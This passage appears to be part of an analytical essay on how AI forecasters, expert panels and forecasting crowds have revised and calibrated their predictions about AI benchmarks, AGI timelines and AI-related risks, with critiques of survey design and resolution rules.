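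The January forecasts show signs of underreaction. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, a period that began before its January forecasts. By January, Opus 4.5 had been out for more than a month, and Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers praising it in December, yet Kokotajlo's January median was no earlier than his November one. A forecaster who moves too little in January has to move further in April, and the April revision then looks like an overreaction to the latest model.

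The case for overreaction seems weak. A coherent forecaster could easily reverse once, and these reversals aren't independent. Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt in August 2025, and in 2026 he lengthened his estimate of the uplift doubling time partly out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions. Cotra doubted her 10% because other forecasters did. All four also used the same METR chart to judge the same few models, so their reversals together count as little more than one observation.

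Revisions also look larger and more common than they are, because people tend to post when they have changed their minds, and readers share the post when the change is large. Someone who tried Opus 4.6 and kept the same forecast usually doesn't write about it. Wiblin suspects that a shift of about a year was typical of people who follow AI closely, but adds that he means "at least the ones who I read". Surveying the same panel repeatedly avoids much of this problem, and so does publishing forecasts on a fixed schedule. The AI Futures Project now plans to publish an update every quarter, which is why its readers heard about its latest revision even though it was small.

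## Expert panels and forecasting crowds asked again

A repeated survey can show how individuals revised their forecasts only if the same people answer both times. Researchers can then compare each person's two answers and count how many people didn't change theirs. A fresh sample can show that opinion in a field has shifted, but not whether anyone changed their mind, since people with different views may have entered the field. On an open forecasting site, people join, revise and stop participating whenever they like, so the median forecast can move by years even if nobody revises their own.

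### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about AI roughly once a month since June 2025, and plans to continue until 2028. The launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives the purpose as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI's future and why. At launch the panel had about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

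In the first survey, in summer 2025, panelists forecast how much AI will affect human society by 2040. They used a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by impact, a bit like an earthquake scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist gave a probability for each level, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

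The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's expected level barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

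The LEAP panel's average forecast rose by 0.2 levels, but about one in four of the 264 panelists changed their forecast by more than a whole level, which is the difference between credit cards and electricity. About 15% (around 40 people) rose by more than a level, 11% (around 29) fell by more than that, and the other 74% stayed within a level of their first answer. If the large movers in both directions moved by a level and a half on average, they nearly cancelled out and added only 0.06 to the panel's average. The average would also have risen by 0.2 if everyone had moved up by that amount, so it doesn't show how much individual panelists changed their forecasts.

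Some of those large moves may be noise. A panelist who has forgotten last year's answer and fills in ten probabilities quickly could easily answer a level higher or lower without having learned anything. The institute could measure this noise by asking a few panelists the same question twice within a week or two, with little news in between.

Some of the 74% who stayed within a level may also have changed their forecasts substantially. For example, a panelist might first give 80% to level 7 and 20% to level 8, for an expected level of 7.2. A year later they might give 10% to level 7, 70% to level 8 and 20% to level 9, for an expected level of 8.1. They would count among the 74% despite now thinking a different level likeliest. In the actual forecasts, the share of experts who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most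 common choice changed from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%.

These revisions are still small compared with the disagreement among panelists. On average, all the experts who answered in 2025 gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040, and nine months later, in 2026, the average was 70%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of several famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter, who could read the same news, gave only 30%, a gap of 51 points.

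The comparison also leaves out everyone who didn't answer twice, roughly a third of the panel if it stayed at about 400 experts and superforecasters. People who lose interest in a monthly AI survey may be those whose views have changed least. If so, the average for the whole panel would have risen by less.

The 2026 survey also asked about AGI for the first time. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

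The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving this century. An expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall probability would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. Anyone who compares a future LEAP survey with this one will have to check that both dates are conditional, or they could report a seven-year revision when no expert had changed their forecast.

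### Vote shares and probabilities

Another question in LEAP's first survey measured something different from what the institute initially reported. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

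A reader objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no separate option. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one covered anything slower, and agreed that the published results should include those words. This defence seems reasonable, though the label may still have influenced what panelists considered slow.

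The reader's other, more serious objection was that a vote share can't simply be read as a probability. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is a forecast of a vote. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the votes may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

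Asking about a vote gave the institute a definite way to resolve a vague question, but it makes revisions hard to interpret. Suppose two panelists both answer 23%. One expects ambiguous progress that 23% of the panel will call rapid, and the other sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid. If both later answer 46%, the second has doubled their probability of rapid progress, while the first may only think that more of the undecided panelists will call it rapid.

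The Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that it would ask many questions again, but its reports on the next two surveys contain no repeated question. They do contain conditional forecasts based on the same scenarios. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If progress is rapid, the median is 5%. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

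After 2030, the institute could ask the same people again and check whether they adopt the forecast that matches what happened. Someone will first have to decide which scenario came true. If panelists split 35%, 40% and 25% among the three scenarios, it won't be clear which forecast they should adopt.

The median expert in the risk survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. It was still evidence that a government was willing to step in, but only a second survey could show how much it changed the panelists' forecasts.

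### A condition that came true years early

An earlier study by the same institute shows how much the lack of a second survey can matter. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

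Participants then estimated the same risk again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. When asked to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert raised the estimate fivefold, to 1.5%. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop it.

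Most participants didn't expect AI to match the team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' probabilities were coherent only if they thought AI was unlikely to pass the evaluation, which the question supposed testers ran in the first quarter of 2026. An expert who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed could give a pass by then at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the expert gave a pass a 10% chance, the risk without one would have to be about 0.17%. The experts had therefore stated in advance a large revision that they mostly didn't expect to make for years, but AI met the condition almost immediately.

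The institute's account gives no revised estimates from the same people, so nobody can compare the 1.5% that the median expert said they would believe with what they came to believe. Some experts may have updated as they said they would, while others may have decided that a test a chatbot could pass in 2025 measured less than they had assumed. That can be a good reason to depart from a conditional forecast, but readers can't distinguish it from an excuse without a second estimate.

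The nearest thing to a second survey came from a different project, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after a laboratory trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the novices with language models completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% with language models and 12% without.

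Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although Active Site's result surprised most of them, only 26 lowered their estimate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

They may have been right not to, because novices' success at a few tasks is only one of many influences on the risk of an outbreak in 2028, and the language models of 2028 will be better than those in the trial. The forecasters did treat such trials as relevant. When they were asked to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the novices with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without them did, they raised their median forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%.

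The returning forecasters' estimates also converged, but Parry and colleagues had shown them each other's forecasts along with the trial results. Either could have caused the convergence, and some of the fall in the median may also have come from forecasters copying the group. To separate the two effects, Parry and colleagues would have had to show a random half of the forecasters only the trial results.

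Twelve of the original 77 forecasters didn't return for the second survey. A footnote in the post puts the original median of all 77 at 0.2%, although the main text gives 0.3%. If the footnote is right, the dropouts tended to give lower numbers, and comparing everyone in the first survey with everyone in the second would have shown no change. Parry and colleagues found the fall because they compared the same 65 people.

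The new survey's starting median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' median without any assumption about AI. Active Site approached the institute about the trial in August 2025, four months after o3 had met the condition in the earlier study. If forecasters had adopted the earlier experts' conditional figure, the starting median should have been closer to 1.5%. This suggests that o3's early pass didn't have the effect the experts had predicted, but the evidence is indirect. The two samples may have contained different people, some forecasters may not have heard about o3's result, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage.

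### Fresh samples of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the medians from all four surveys.

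| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The first two medians are only two years apart, but a median should drift later as years pass without the event. Six years had passed, so researchers in 2022 were more optimistic about the pace of AI than those in 2016.

The largest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the median moved twelve years earlier. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in between is an obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also changed whom it asked. In 2022 it invited people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and the survey's other records. Comparing the answers from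 only the original two conferences in both years would show how much of the change came from the wider sample. The move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret because the last survey drew on the same six venues as the 2023 survey.

Even then, we can't tell how individuals revised their forecasts. The median could have moved five years because most researchers changed their forecasts by about that much, or because some changed theirs by twenty years and others not at all. The two surveys may also have reached different people, since many who answered in 2024 may have been students in 2016.

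Changing the wording of the question moves the date much further than eight years of news did. In the last survey, the median date for machines being able to automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. Over the whole series, the median for machine intelligence moved only 19 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for machine intelligence. The researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large, but they think differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions contribute to it.

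Question format can matter even more when probabilities are small. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median estimate of 5%. When people were asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. If a survey had used the first format one year and the second the next, the median would have fallen by a factor of 750,000 even without new evidence.

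The trend in AI Impacts' dates can still be meaningful. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions in 2023 were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. If the phrase "every task" makes people answer thirty years too early in every survey, subtracting one survey's date from another's removes the error. But people may come to read the same words differently. A researcher in 2016 might have pictured "every task" as including plumbing and surgery, while one who had spent a year using chatbots might have thought mostly of computer work. The date would then move earlier partly because respondents had an easier question in mind.

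Another difficulty is that the people who respond may not represent the field. For the last survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it used 1,580. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. If company researchers' share of the sample keeps shrinking and they expect faster progress than academics, the surveys will understate how far opinion in the whole field has moved.

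The AI Digest survey, open that same winter, gives some idea of how much it matters who is asked. Its median date for high-level machine intelligence, which it limited to cognitive tasks, was 2030, twelve years earlier than AI Impacts'. That difference is as large as the biggest shift in AI Impacts' series, and it comes from asking different people a slightly different question at almost the same time.

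Researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey before GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 existed, so it also can't show how they reacted to the models that changed other forecasters' minds in 2025 and 2026. A newspaper reader in September 2026 could easily have mistaken the 2042 estimate for researchers' current view, although it was 21 months old.

In the survey's best-known result, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and by the end of 2024 the median was 10%. Opinion may have changed less than this doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more. If that share had been 49%, the median would have been below 10%, and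 quite possibly still 5%. The share of researchers who give at least a fixed probability, such as 10%, would be a better number to compare across surveys.

### Metaculus's two questions on AGI

Metaculus is a public forecasting site where anyone can register, give a distribution of dates and revise it later. News reports often cite the medians of its two long-running questions about AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and the other for a more capable one. Since 2025 the two medians haven't moved together, even though both groups of forecasters read the same news about the same models.

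The questions' detailed criteria partly explain this. For the weaker system, a single AI must pass the kind of Turing test once used for a chatbot prize (in which judges try to tell the AI from a human), do well on a test of common-sense language, and score as well as a good student on a school mathematics exam after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The stronger system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer expert questions across many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

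A new model that programs far better than its predecessors is therefore weak evidence about either date. The programming part of the stronger question was never likely to be the last part met, and a robot that can build the car may depend on quite different research. For the weaker question, forecasters have to consider whether anybody will run the tests. AI companies also train their models on text that may include many old exams, which could disqualify a model that is easily good enough. A forecaster could reasonably move the weaker system's date later because nobody is running the tests and, in the same week, move the stronger system's date earlier because of a robotics result. The stronger criteria don't include the Atari game, so the weaker question doesn't have to resolve first.

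The passage of time also moves the two medians by different amounts. As an invented example, suppose that at the start of 2025 the crowd gave the weaker system a 20% chance of arriving within eighteen months and the stronger one a 4% chance. Suppose too that it put about 15% on each year around the median for the weaker system, and 6% on each year around the median for the stronger one. If neither arrived in those eighteen months, the first median would move about eight months later and the second about four, even if the crowd's opinion about AI had not changed. The median for an event that people think is close will usually move faster, because more of its probability lies in the months that have just passed.

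When forecasters stop visiting the site, their old forecasts can keep the median from changing. Suppose 100 people all forecast 2035, and a year later the 40 who are still active have moved to 2030. If the site counts everyone's last forecast equally, the median is still 2035, and a reader would conclude that the crowd had ignored the year's news. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight, but the median then depends more on recent visitors, and people may be more likely to visit after a striking release.

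New members can move the median even when no one revises a forecast. If 21 people join the imagined crowd and forecast 2030, the crowd has 61 forecasts of 2030 and 60 of 2035, so the median moves from 2035 to 2030. The 40 active members had already made their revisions before this shift. A crowd's median can therefore stay still when members revise and move later, when readers will probably connect the change with whatever model came out that week.

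Metaculus could separate these effects by following only the accounts that forecast both before and after a release, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its 264 panelists. It could also report how that group's probability for a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, changed. This would still leave out people who saw the new model, decided their old forecast was still right and didn't enter it again.

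## Calibration and repeated error on AI questions

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2042, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have resolved, so readers can check how well calibrated the forecasters were. Forecasters can be well calibrated without revising their probabilities well.

Augenblick and Rabin's forgetful forecaster, who uses only the latest signal, shows that someone can be well calibrated and still revise far too much. Suppose a question starts at 50% and twenty signals follow, each right 75% of the time. The forecaster then always says 75% or 25%, and these forecasts are well calibrated. But each new signal has a 37.5% chance of contradicting the one before, which moves the forecast by 50 points. By the time the question resolves, movement averages about 2.0, eight times the initial uncertainty of 0.25. Someone who remembered all twenty signals would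 usually be almost certain of the right answer by then, while the forgetful forecaster is still at 75% or 25%, with an expected Brier score of 0.19.

Someone can also revise soundly and still be badly calibrated because they started from the wrong probability. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who followed Bayes' rule but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. Even with a hundred series, the movement test flagged them only 6% of the time, about as often as it flags people who make no error. A simpler test, which checks whether revisions tend to drift in one direction, flagged them 52% of the time. The usual complaint about people who forecast AI is that they drift this way, starting too low and then repeatedly revising upward.

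Real forecasters can be well calibrated and still revise their forecasts too much. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found only 3% overconfidence in about 495,000 forecasts by 2,860 members of the Good Judgment Project. As information came in, the forecasters' confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy. Yet Augenblick and Rabin measured the 20% excess movement in largely the same data.

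### Two years of forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt's research group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

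*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results. On MATH, the record was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slightly faster than expected on a video benchmark and slightly slower on one that tests whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

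The forecasters did not expect MATH scores to pass 50% until June 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. He suspects most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, though hardly any had written down a prediction.

The MATH result came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published its score on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about how fast scores could jump, but the example shows that the direction of a single error can mean little.

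Hypermind's interface caused some of the error, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He didn't think it would have done so for the MATH result. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without this limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

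A commenter suggested that forecasters should look up how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. Scores on LAMBADA, for example, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The advice seems good, since the best score on a new benchmark is often low because few people have tried it.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Metaculus forecasts were slightly higher than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median MMLU forecast in July was 72.5%, which Steinhardt warned then was too low because combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. The MMLU result was 86.4%, according to a 2023 post that the journalist Kelsey Piper co-drafted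 for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

Steinhardt had recorded his reasons as well as his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. His MATH forecast was mostly right for the reasons he had given. Several of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. He had also assumed that each new record-holder would keep all the advantages of the last one, but the 2023 record-holder had much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva.

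### Benchmarks too low, compute too high

Metaculus ran a larger set of AI questions, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and checked where each result fell in the crowd's final distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, results should fall above the median about as often as below it.

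On average across all 69 questions, the crowd's forecasts showed no evidence of bias, but they erred in opposite directions on different topics. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Its economic forecasts were slightly too high, though that could be chance.

One interpretation is that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto is cautious about this interpretation because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One compute question covered the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

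The crowd was also overconfident. When it expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th percentile and its median. If the crowd were calibrated, results should fall between those two points four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including experts and superforecasters, forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table compares the probabilities that experts and superforecasters assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

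| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks aren't terrible, since outcomes with a 20 to 45% chance happen often. The superforecasters did clearly worse. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, according to Steinhardt. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, and many of the superforecasters probably hadn't heard about it. They raised their forecasts in the second stage, but not by enough. One wrote that the Hypermind result was a warning not to underestimate progress. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score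 on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

Superforecasters and experts had nearly the same accuracy across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' general skill doesn't seem to be at fault. Both groups were also too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

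Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule of predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, so a forecaster's overall score can be a poor guide to how they handle questions about fast-changing subjects.

### Forecasts that new models soon overtook

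The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has made the same kind of error more recently. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The question resolves on the best score, so the result will be 33% or higher.

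The four-year miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, so it missed by about three.

Chance matters more on such a small test, especially when only the best score counts. A model that solves each problem with a 14% probability has about a 5% chance of solving five or more. If ten such models take the test independently, the chance that at least one solves five or more is 39%. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the true chance is probably lower. Still, forecasters who predict a record should allow for lucky runs as well as better models.

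The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are harder to excuse. In the spring 2026 survey, which started from a record of 1.5 hours, the median year-end forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the predicted rise had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left.

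METR published an update in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate since May, it passed eight hours around October and would be near 14 hours by the end of December. The median expert had expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. The year-end question hasn't resolved yet, but both groups' medians look much too low.

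### Whether the revisions were too small

If a forecaster's errors keep the same sign after each surprise, their revisions have been too small. They could do better by adding their usual error to the next forecast. Researchers test for this pattern by regressing errors on revisions.

Hypermind's MMLU forecasts fit this description best. In the first year, the crowd expected a rise of 13 points, and the actual rise was 24. For the second year, it expected only about 4.5 more points, and the actual rise was 18. The forecasters accepted the new record as a starting point, but expected progress to slow sharply just after it had been faster than they predicted. The smaller room left below 100% explains little of this, because even in log-odds, which allow for the ceiling, the predicted rise was 53% of the actual rise in the first year and 20% in the second.

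Other forecasters learned from earlier errors, though some then predicted too much progress. Steinhardt at first expected less progress than the Hypermind crowd but was later about right on both benchmarks. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, with an interquartile range of 70.7% to 79.5%. The actual result was 69.6%, just below that range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the AI Digest respondents were roughly right on most benchmarks, with Cybench the main exception.

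Before 2022, there was also weak evidence that the Metaculus crowd expected too much AI progress. In the discussion under *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one participant cites an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions that found this, and therefore advises against updating strongly on MATH and MMLU. He grants that the two benchmarks are more relevant than an average AI question. That weighting seems fair, though the later misses have added to the case that forecasters underestimate progress.

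The LEAP panel and the Hypermind crowd were also different people, so their making the same mistake shows that the second group didn't learn from the first, but it doesn't show that anyone revised too little. The tournament's superforecasters are better evidence of revising too little on MATH, since they raised their forecasts after Minerva and were still too low.

Another objection is that the outcomes of these questions share a cause, so they count as only a few independent trials. In June 2023, GPT-4 held the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the MATH record, so anyone who underestimated GPT-4 would have been wrong on both. According to Piper's post, machine-learning experts in 2016 had expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language. Most of the famous misses since then have the same cause, the rapid improvement of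 language models.

The four tournament questions show how much this matters. Each percentage in the table can be read as the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. If the questions were unrelated, a calibrated group's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The average of four would then be as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about 0.1% of the time. But if one cause completely determined all four results, the four percentages would amount to a single draw, and those chances would be about 25% and 10%. The evidence that the superforecasters were miscalibrated is therefore overwhelming if the questions are unrelated, but only suggestive if one cause determined all the results.

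A standard formula gives the number of unrelated questions that n related ones are worth, if their errors have an average correlation of r:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmark questions provide as much evidence as 1.8 unrelated ones, and adding more benchmarks cannot raise that number above 2. Forecasts for later years help more because they test whether people have accounted for the common cause. The record by year is mixed. Forecasts for 2022 were far too low, those for 2023 were good from some crowds and far too low from others, those for 2025 were roughly right, and LEAP's for 2026 are too low again.

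This is evidence of a moderate tendency to underestimate benchmark scores, with the worst errors in the upper tail. Giving more probability to very high scores seems safer than adding a few points to every median. The serious mistake in 2021 was treating 50% on MATH as practically impossible, and the Metaculus crowd's overshoot on MATH shows the risk of raising every median.

### Resolution rules and ceilings

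Whether a forecast turns out too high or too low can depend on the question's resolution rules. The paper that set the 2023 MATH record also included a method that raised the score by about ten points, but that version didn't count because it was trained on data the rules excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been close to 80%, and the Metaculus median of 76.3% would have been slightly low instead of too high. A few weeks after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code. Steinhardt's rules banned calculators, so that result wouldn't have counted even if it had come in time.

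Time horizons have a worse problem, because METR can run out of long enough tasks. In May 2026 it said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and put Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Suppose one forecaster had a median of 20 hours with an 80% chance of exceeding 16, and another had a median of 100 hours with a 97% chance. A result of "at least 16" gives them Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.0009 on that threshold. Both scores are good, but nobody can tell from the result which median was better. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast had a median of 24 hours, which couldn't be checked either until METR added longer tasks.

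The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of the ceiling, so it could have been measured on the same tasks through at least two more doublings. Forecasters could also state the ceiling in the question and agree in advance that any result above it will settle only whether the horizon exceeded the ceiling.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks, which raise the limit on the horizons it can measure but also change the test, as *Time Horizon 1.1* did in January. Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that two-minute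 tasks were hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who was surprised by the earlier jump may have underestimated the effect of this unevenness more than the speed of AI progress, and would be wrong to expect the same effect to help later models.

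### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

The tournament offers the most direct test so far of whether a good record on benchmarks identifies the people to trust about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, including existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

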